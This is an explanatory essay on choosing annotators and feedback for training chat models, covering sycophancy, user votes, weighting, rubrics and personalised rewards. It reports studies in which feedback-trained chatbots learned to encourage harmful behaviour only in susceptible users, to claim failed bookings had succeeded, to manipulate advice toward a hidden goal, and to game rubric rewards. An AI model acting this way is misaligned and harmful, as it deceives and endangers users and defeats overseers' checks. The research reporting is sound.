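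Before the release, automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, and some were worried about its tone and style. None of them explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI's release checks didn't test for it. Despite the testers' concerns, OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

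The A/B test was a poor check for this fault. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side votes and patterns of use, and the update had just added those thumbs ratings to the training. A model trained to earn thumbs-up should do well on a test that counts them, whether or not its answers are good.

The expert testers had a better chance of noticing because they applied a different standard. They were experienced designers of model behaviour, not surgeons or lawyers, so the episode gives little evidence about the value of professional training in a user's field. But it is a good reason to keep some judges whose opinions don't feed into the training. OpenAI said afterwards that it would let testers' impressions block a release even when the A/B results looked good.

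### Learning to manipulate a few users

A model that flatters everybody is easy to catch, and OpenAI withdrew its update within days. Williams, Carroll and colleagues had already studied a problem that would be much harder to notice in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, on positive and negative ratings from simulated users played by other language models.

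In one scenario, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and gave it good ratings for encouraging them. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot learned to encourage them. In another, a chatbot tried to book a ticket and got an error that the user couldn't see. It learned to say that the booking had succeeded.

Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the therapy users susceptible. Descriptions of these users implied that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. The other 98% gave the chatbot good ratings for sound advice. The trained model encouraged harmful behaviour in the susceptible users and behaved properly with everyone else.

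Such a small group can have this effect because a model that can tell the two groups apart doesn't have to compromise between them. Its average reward is

0.98 × (reward from most users) + 0.02 × (reward from susceptible users)

It can raise the second part without lowering the first. A smaller susceptible group gives the model fewer examples to learn from, but doesn't change which behaviour scores best.

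The remedies tested worked poorly. Adding safety data barely reduced the harm in the therapy scenario, even when it made up 75% of the training data, though it improved the model's scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations stopped the lies about bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead.

All of these users were simulated, and the researchers designed their ratings to be exploitable. The study shows that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often real users would cause it. The study also identifies a disadvantage of replacing annotators with users. A chat model normally has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can only learn tricks that work on annotators in general. It may have a lot of information about a user from the conversation,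 and more if the product stores memories.

Later studies have tested how real people respond to manipulation. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which GPT-4o gave advice while pursuing a hidden objective. The odds that people chose the worse option rose five- to eightfold. If 25% would have chosen it anyway, between 63% and 73% would choose it after the manipulation. Participants still rated the advisers as helpful, so a thumbs-up button would probably not have exposed the manipulation.

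*When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) casts doubt on the idea that a fixed group of people is susceptible. People's compliance varied with how a message was framed, such as whether it appealed to authority or urgency, and some effects lasted at least a week. A company therefore couldn't solve the problem by identifying the most gullible 2% of its customers, since someone who sees through flattery at work may not do so during a divorce.

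### What lay raters miss in emotional support

Even without manipulation, people may not recognise what an answer does. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 answer roughly 3,000 Reddit posts in which people vented or asked for advice. It answered each post once with no role, once as a close friend and once as a therapist. LLM judges then scored how far each answer soothed the writer, reframed the situation or endorsed the writer's view of events, including who was to blame.

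The versions playing a friend and a therapist both soothed more than the version with no role. The friend also endorsed more and reframed less, while the therapist did the opposite. The person with the collapsing marriage could hear from the friend that the spouse is selfish, and from the therapist that the spouse may be frightened too.

The researchers then showed 90 of the answers to 94 American adults recruited through Prolific. These lay raters found the friend and the therapist about equally helpful (2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4). Two clinically trained raters examined 60 of the same answers and both identified a form of endorsement in 30 instances, but a majority of lay raters noticed it in only 18 of those. Preference labels from these lay raters would do little to stop a model from agreeing with whatever the user believes.

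The study is less clear about users and experts than its title implies. The lay raters judged replies to strangers, so they were more like paid annotators than people seeking support. People in distress might enjoy agreement more than these raters did, as the high share of thumbs-up in Claude conversations with potential for distortion suggests. The clinical raters agreed only moderately with each other about endorsement (κ = 0.40). They recorded what the answers did without saying which were more helpful, so the study doesn't show that experts preferred the therapist's answers. Endorsement is also sometimes appropriate, since some spouses are to blame.

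### Who gives feedback

Very few users give explicit feedback. On Meta's chatbot, about one answer in 1,000 received a heart, mostly in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing. The training data treated all the other answers as negative examples, though most users who didn't leave a heart probably weren't rejecting the answer. The data doesn't distinguish a surgeon who reads a correct two-line answer and closes the window from one who found the answer useless.

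Hearts come disproportionately from people who are enjoying a chat, while follow-up messages over-represent people who want something fixed. Of the WildChat conversations that Shi and colleagues searched, 13,582 contained a sign of dissatisfaction and 5,447 a sign of satisfaction, together at most 12.8% of the total. WildChat's users are also unusual. Combining the two signals would give a company more varied feedback, but still none from people who got what they needed and left.

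Heavy users can dominate the feedback even if they are a small minority. Suppose a service has 100 heavy users who each send 200 messages a month and 900 light users who each send 10. It offers a side-by-side vote after every message, and heavy users respond 1% of the time and light users 0.5%. That produces 200 votes from heavy users and 45 from light ones. Suppose also that 70% of heavy users prefer a curt email, like the office manager, but only 40% of light users do. (All of these figures are invented.)

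| What the company counts | Heavy users' share | Preference for the curt email |
|---|---|---|
| Every user once, including those who never vote | 10% | 43% |
| Every message, including those without a vote | 69% | 61% |
| Every vote | 82% | 64% |
| At most one vote from each person | 66% | 60% |

Most users prefer the friendly email, but the curt one gets more votes. A reward model trained on every vote would score the curt email about 0.60 higher. On the same assumptions as for the legal briefs (λ = 0.1), a model trained with those scores would write the curt email almost 400 times as often as the friendly one. If every user had voted once, it would write the friendly email about 17 times as often as the curt one.

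Counting only one vote per person barely helps, because about 87% of heavy users vote at least once in the month and only 5% of light users do. The company knows how often each person uses the service, so it could give light users' votes more weight. But about 44 light users would then represent all 900, and people who vote may want different emails from people who don't.

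## Whose preferences should count, and how can labels be matched to them?

Giving light users' votes extra weight makes sense if every person should count equally. But a company could instead count every message equally, or give more weight to messages where a bad answer would do more harm. Each choice calls for a different annotator pool, so whether a pool is mismatched depends on which choice is made.

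### One service, several ideal pools

Suppose 1,000 people send 10,000 messages a month, and the 20% who are heavy users send 60% of the messages. Yeh and colleagues found about the same concentration among Duke's clinicians. Suppose also that 70% of heavy users and 40% of light users prefer short answers without explanations.

Weighing messages by possible harm takes two more assumptions. A bad answer does 100 times as much harm in a serious message, such as a question about medication, as in an ordinary one. And 1% of heavy users' messages are serious, compared with 4% of light users' messages. Heavy users' messages then carry 6,000 × (0.99 + 0.01 × 100) = 11,940 units of possible harm, and light users' messages carry 4,000 × (0.96 + 0.04 × 100) = 19,840. (Only the concentration of use comes from real data.)

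| What the company counts | Heavy users' share of the ideal pool | Labels favouring short answers | What the trained model writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person equally | 20% | 46% | Explanations about 5 times as often |
| Each message equally | 60% | 58% | Short answers about 25 times as often |
| Each message by possible harm | 38% | 51% | Short answers about 1.7 times as often |

The last column uses the same assumptions as the legal brief example (λ = 0.1). A pool that perfectly meets one of these standards can produce the opposite model from a pool that perfectly meets another.

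### The case against favouring demanding users

In this example, 540 of the 1,000 users prefer explanations, but counting messages produces a model that almost never explains anything, which gives the heavy users what they want and leaves the others worse off.

The number of messages is also a poor measure of how much someone benefits. A person who returns to a conversation about their marriage 200 times would get 40 times the weight of someone who asks five questions and leaves satisfied. People who got bad answers and gave up would get no weight. Heavy users are probably also better at getting what they want by other means, such as telling the model to be brief.

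Experts are also few, and money spent on their labels can't pay for labels on everything else. But favouring experts on questions of fact also helps other people. A wrong answer to a surgeon can hurt a patient who has never used the model, and a lawyer who marks down an invented precedent also protects laypeople who ask for briefs. The case against favouring demanding users is therefore strong for matters of taste and much weaker for matters of fact.

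### Coyne's three roles for annotators

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators. They can extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. They can give evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they can hold some authority of their own, because they represent the population and the company has agreed to respect their choices.

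The table shows what this implies for hiring.

| Role | Experts | Ordinary users | Representative sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | Useful if they judge as the designers would | Useful on the same condition | Unnecessary |
| Evidence about facts | The best choice in their own field | Useful only if they have relevant knowledge | Of little use, though varied people may notice different harms |
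| Evidence about a community's views | No special value, unless they are good at predicting those views | Useful as part of a sample | The best choice |
| Authority | No extra say | A say only as members of the sample | Essential |

The annotators' role also determines how a company should treat disagreement. If their job is to extend the designers' judgement, the designers can overrule them. If they are reporting a fact, low agreement is a warning sign. If they are reporting a community's views or exercising authority, the company should expect them to disagree, and removing the dissenters would defeat the purpose of consulting them.

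Coyne classes InstructGPT as extension because OpenAI wrote that it was aligning the model to its researchers' preferences. By that standard, the labelers weren't mismatched even if their taste differed from customers'. Coyne places Anthropic's early work closer to evidence, since the company mostly let workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves.

On this view, the surgeon's question about a blood thinner calls for evidence from people with medical training. The tone of the office manager's emails is mainly for the company to decide, perhaps after finding out what customers like. Heavy use would not give users extra authority, but their preferences would be good evidence of what heavy users want.

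The conversation about the marriage doesn't fit a single role. Clinicians and follow-up studies can give evidence on the factual question of whether forty agreeing answers in a row harm people. But how far a model should challenge an adult's account of their own marriage is partly a question of values. Coyne would let either the designers or a representative sample settle questions on which reasonable people persistently disagree.

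Coyne therefore recommends separate labelling processes for separate qualities, such as accuracy and offensiveness. The company would still have to decide how much each quality counts, and Coyne accepts that this raises the same question of who should decide. The argument is conceptual, and Coyne calls for experiments on how instructions affect annotators' judgements.

### Sending hard items to experts

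A company that wants experts for their knowledge can save money by sending them only the items that other annotators are likely to get wrong. *Predicting Annotation Difficulty to Improve Task Routing and Model Performance* (Yang, Tar and colleagues, 2019) tested this on about 4,700 clinical trial summaries in which crowdworkers had marked the phrases that described treatments.

A model predicted which sentences the crowdworkers would find difficult. Five people with advanced medical training then re-marked the 1,000 hardest summaries and 1,000 random ones, for $3,000 in total. The researchers trained models on different mixtures of the labels and tested them on summaries marked by medical experts. The F1 score combines the share of marked phrases that were correct with the share of correct phrases that the model found.

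| Training labels | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Crowdworkers only | 65.3 |
| Crowdworkers, with 1,000 random summaries redone by experts | 68.3 |
| Crowdworkers, with the 1,000 hardest summaries redone by experts | 70.3 |
| Crowdworkers only, with the hardest sentences counting for less | 68.8 |

Giving the experts the hard summaries made their time more valuable. But a separate experiment, shown in the last row, achieved about 70% of the gain without buying any new labels. A company should try discounting the labels it trusts least before paying experts to replace them.

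Disagreement between crowdworkers correlated only weakly with difficulty, at about 0.3. Giving less weight to sentences with high predicted disagreement raised the score only from 65.3 to 65.5. A company that sent experts only the disputed items would miss those that untrained annotators agree on but get wrong, such as a well-written legal brief that cites an invented precedent.

Finding phrases in a summary is an easier case than judging chat answers because it has a more definite right answer. Experts also marked the test, so their labels may have helped partly by teaching the model the test's conventions.

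*ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much experts might change preference labels. Three physicians independently relabelled each of 7,034 pairs of answers to medical prompts, taken from Arena and another public dataset. Their labels matched the originals only 60–64% of the time. However, all three physicians agreed on 55.2% of pairs and split two to one on the rest, so two physicians chosen at random agreed about 70% of the time (0.552 + 0.448 / 3). The physicians therefore disagreed with the original labels only 6 to 10 percentage points more often than with each other. With so many pairs, chance alone probably doesn't explain that difference, but careless original votes could explain part of it.

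Newer systems also divide work between people and language models. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026) describes one for product data in online shopping. The system estimates which items a model can label directly, which need more computation and which a person should check. It shares a weakness with expert routing, because both have to detect when a confident label is wrong.

Routing can reduce judgement mismatch on questions of fact, but it doesn't resolve differences in taste or help with prompts and late messages that never reach the labelling queue.

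### Giving some labels more weight

A company that has some labels from experts can give those labels more weight. If lawyers supplied 5% of the labels on legal briefs and the company wanted their labels to have 25% of the influence, it would give each lawyer's label a weight of 0.25 / 0.05 = 5 and every other label a weight of 0.75 / 0.95 ≈ 0.79.

Weighting makes the result less precise, because it now depends heavily on a few labels. By the standard formula for effective sample size, 10,000 labels with these weights are only about as informative as 5,400 equally weighted ones. If the 500 labels from lawyers came from only three people, the reward model would also learn those three people's quirks.

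Another approach, a 2024 method by Ramesh and colleagues that Coyne cites, gives priority to groups with worse cumulative loss, meaning those whose choices the model has predicted least well. In the example of the briefs, most general annotators picked the fluent one and most lawyers picked the sound one. If training minimised the larger of the two groups' average penalties, the reward model would score the briefs equally, because favouring either brief would raise the penalty for the group that mostly picked the other.

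That result doesn't depend on how many lawyers there are, so a small group can't be outvoted. But the reward model still wouldn't prefer the sound brief, even though the lawyers are right. The method would also protect a small group that was wrong, so it suits disputes about taste or fairness better than disputes about facts. It works only if the company knows which group each annotator belongs to and has chosen the right groups, since protecting women and men equally may do nothing for surgeons.

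### Rubrics written by professionals

Instead of asking a professional to judge thousands of answers, a company can ask for a rubric, a list of things that a good answer should include or avoid. An LLM judge then checks each answer against the list. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turn the results into a reward with the formula

r(x, y) = Σ w_j c_j(x, y) / Σ w_j

Here c_j is 1 if answer y meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't, and w_j is the criterion's weight. For the surgeon's question, a rubric might give 5 points for the right stopping time, 5 for taking the failing kidneys into account and 2 for saying what to check before the operation. An answer that ignored the kidneys but met the other criteria would score 7/12, or 0.58.

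The best-known medical rubrics come from HealthBench, a test that OpenAI built with 262 physicians from 60 countries. It covers 5,000 conversations, according to *Introducing HealthBench*. In 2026, OpenAI added HealthBench Professional, which *InclusionMed* (2026) describes as 525 cases based on clinicians' own queries. At least three physicians reviewed each case, according to OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026). *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese counterpart, has 2,500 cases with 30 criteria each and gives no credit to an answer that meets fewer than ten.

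The kind of rubric used in these tests can also serve as a reward. Gunjal and colleagues trained a small model on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested it on 1,000 others. The model scored 34.8% when trained with physicians' rubrics. Rubrics that a language model wrote with access to a reference answer worked about as well (35.9%), while those written without one did worse (32.0%). All of them beat training with a judge that simply rated each answer from 1 to 10 (23.9%). If most of the useful expertise is in the reference answer, a company could ask a professional for one good answer to each prompt and have a model write the rubric.

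*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, gives a more favourable result for human-written criteria. It cites a test in which replacing model-written criteria with experts' criteria raised judges' accuracy by about 27%. The test measured only judges' accuracy, though, and a more accurate judge doesn't guarantee a better model after training.

Lyu and colleagues also compared rubrics drafted by GPT-5.1 with versions that physicians had revised. The table shows how a small Qwen model scored after training on each.

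| Training | HealthBench, hard cases | HealthBench, overall | Separate test of medical safety and ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2% | 40.6% | 66.1% |
| Drafted rubrics | 21.2% | 46.9% | 85.3% |
| Rubrics revised by physicians | 22.9% | 51.0% | 81.7% |

The physicians' revisions added little on the hard cases, more overall, and nothing on the separate safety test. But the drafts already included some expert input, because GPT-5.1 had been shown which answer the physicians preferred. The comparison therefore measures the value of the physicians' editing, not of their judgement as a whole.

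The physicians' work took 632 hours and cost $15,172.80, or about $2.16 per prompt. The cost was low partly because the physicians earned $24 an hour; at $150 an hour, it would have been about $95,000. The researchers later condensed the rubrics into 119 general principles that a model could use to write rubrics for new questions without further help from physicians. Training on rubrics for another 16,872 questions raised the score on hard cases to 27.2%.

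### How a model can satisfy the rubric and get worse

A model trained on a rubric learns to satisfy the rubric, which may leave out much of what makes an answer good. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on medical prompts, then used three leading language models to compare its answers with those of the original model. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without the rubrics.

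The training had made answers more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, and less than 9% rewarded it for being correct or leaving something out. A criterion such as "cites a relevant precedent" also rewards inclusion rather than correctness, since an invented precedent may satisfy it.

A largely automated process wrote those rubrics, but in HealthBench, whose rubrics physicians wrote, about 76% of the weight also rewards including something. The trained model's HealthBench score kept rising even while the judges without rubrics preferred the original model, so some of the gains that Gunjal, Lyu and their colleagues report could come from the same effect. Lyu's model also improved on a general test without medical rubrics, which suggests that this effect doesn't explain all of its gains.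 No physicians compared Mahmoud's answers, and LLM judges may have disliked their length more than physicians would.

The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that GPT-5.4 beat physicians on HealthBench Professional, even though the physicians had unlimited time and web access. The model may well give better answers, but a busy doctor is also less likely than a language model to write down every point on a grading checklist, and the benchmark's length adjustment may not fully correct for that.

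The LLM judge that applies a rubric adds its own errors. In Mahmoud's experiment with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, the share of newly credited criteria that all three stronger models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) confirmed that even GPT-4.1, HealthBench's standard grader, agrees only moderately well with physicians on individual criteria, scoring 0.71 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

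Rubrics can address judgement mismatch by bringing in knowledge that ordinary annotators lack, but they don't help with faults that the professional who wrote them didn't think to list. A rubric for one answer also can't show that the same kind of answer has already appeared forty times.

### Checkable rewards

When a program can verify an answer, it can replace the LLM judge. Gunjal and colleagues point out that the program's reward is a rubric with a single criterion, such as whether the answer matches a known result or the code passes its tests. Annotators' taste or ignorance cannot affect this score, although the people who wrote the tests may have missed something.

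Many professional tasks are partly checkable. *InclusionMed* describes PhysicianBench, in which AI agents work through 100 cases in a simulated patient record system. Its 670 checkpoints use programs to inspect the record and rubrics to grade reasoning and documentation. *ExecRubrics* (2026) proposes rubrics that run as programs and use tools. Such a rubric could look up every precedent in a legal brief and would catch invented ones more reliably than a hurried lawyer, but it could not judge the tone of an email.

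Most of the cost is in building the checks. Training on them can also worsen qualities they don't measure, so a brief could have perfect citations and a poor argument.

### Better tools for ordinary annotators

Annotators can use checking tools too. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes using both people and language models to clean up public preference data. People first labelled a small set carefully. The researchers then trained a reward model, found the pairs it got wrong and searched the public data for similar ones. Language models labelled those, guided by the closest human-labelled examples. The researchers repeated this process eight times, then used an automatic stage to extend the cleanup to millions of pairs.

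In a one-round test, filtering new data with language models alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while filtering with people raised the score by 2.3 points. Another comparison varied the resources available to the people.

| What annotators could use | Reward model's average score |
|---|---|
| No new labels | 71.0 |
| The conversation and the two answers | 71.4 |
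| The same, plus notes and guidelines from a language model | 72.1 |
| The same, plus search engines, AI assistants and a strict protocol | 74.2 |

The same annotators worked under all three conditions, so most of the improvement came from better information and procedures. Like Wu and Aji's results with planted mistakes, this suggests that a company may not need specialists to catch many factual errors and could instead require annotators to look up citations.

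The finished 8-billion-parameter model scored 86.5% on the hardest part of a test for bias towards style, compared with 49.3% for a predecessor of the same size. But it was designed to do well on general benchmarks. Careful curation can remove mistakes from labels, but it doesn't show whether heavy users, light users or surgeons would agree with the remaining labels.

### A reward model for each user

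When people want different things and nobody is wrong, better labels won't produce one score that suits everyone. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues that adapting models to individuals would help people with minority tastes without making anyone else worse off.

In *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, Li, Lipton and Leqi (2024) add the user as an input to the reward model, so r(x, y) becomes r(x, y, u). Training produces a list of numbers that represents each known user's tastes, and the reward model combines this list with the text. New users get a generic list until the system has more data about them. The reward model can then score the curt email highly for the office manager and the friendly one highly for the newcomer.

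The case for personalised reward models is so far stronger than their measured results. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models on 2,830 questions from users whose personal criteria were known. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer to satisfy those criteria and another to avoid them. The best reward model picked the answer meant to satisfy them at most 75.94% of the time, and models trained specifically for personalisation did so about 49–68% of the time.

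The best model was Gemini 3 Flash, which may have had an advantage because it was judging its own answers. More importantly, it was right three quarters of the time without knowing anything about the user, so many of the preferences probably aren't very personal. Human raters also found the rejected answers somewhat less helpful in general. The test was unfair to the personalised models because it contained only one question from each user, and some of these models need several.

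Lack of data would also be a problem in practice. At the voting rate assumed earlier for heavy users, someone who sends 200 messages a month would cast about two votes a month and need about two years to cast 50. Light users would stay on the generic model for much longer. Personalisation based on votes would therefore help power users first, although a company could instead ask people what they like.

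A model that learns each user's preferences may also reinforce that user's errors. The person with the collapsing marriage might get a model that blames the spouse, and a layperson who likes fluent briefs might get more invented precedents. Gârbacea recognises the risks of filter bubbles and manipulation, and proposes applying the same safety limits to everyone while letting other preferences vary. That is sensible for length or formality, but harder to apply to agreement, because agreeing with a user can be a harmless matter of tone in one message and become a serious fault over forty messages.

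Personalised rewards also give no weight to people outside the conversation. The spouse never rates an answer, and neither does the surgeon's patient.

### Keeping a record of who gave which label

A company needs to know whose labels it has to choose sensibly between these remedies. In 2024, Li and colleagues found no public preference data from human annotators that recorded more about them than an ID number. An ID is useful for checking whether one person dominates the labels and whether people contradict themselves, but it doesn't show an annotator's occupation.

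*Xpertbench* (2026), a test of 1,346 professional tasks with rubrics, describes its contributors better. About 61% are affiliated with leading Chinese universities, and all have at least three years of professional experience. Together they hold 183 legal qualifications and 163 medical licences. Readers can tell from these details that the rubrics may reflect Chinese practice and that an American hospital should be cautious about using them.

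A useful public report on preference labels would give the number of annotators, their fields of work, how often they use chat models, how the company chose them, and how many labels the most prolific supplied. It would also say where the prompts came from, what instructions and tools the annotators had, how much of each conversation they saw, and how often they disagreed. A similar summary of user traffic would let outsiders compare the annotators with the users. Coyne adds a reason to publish these details: a company that says it follows experts or the public, but screens out everyone who disagrees with its designers, shifts responsibility onto people who never had much influence.

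Individual labels need more protection. A surgeon in a small town who speaks three languages may be easy to identify even without a name. A company could publish totals and let approved researchers study the individual records, with code numbers in place of names.

Internally, the company should keep every annotator's label on every pair, not just the majority's choice. It could then use those labels and the annotators' backgrounds to recalculate the example at the start of this section with heavy users at 20%, 38% or 60% of the pool, and see which answers change. If it had saved only the majority's choices, it would have to pay people to label everything again.
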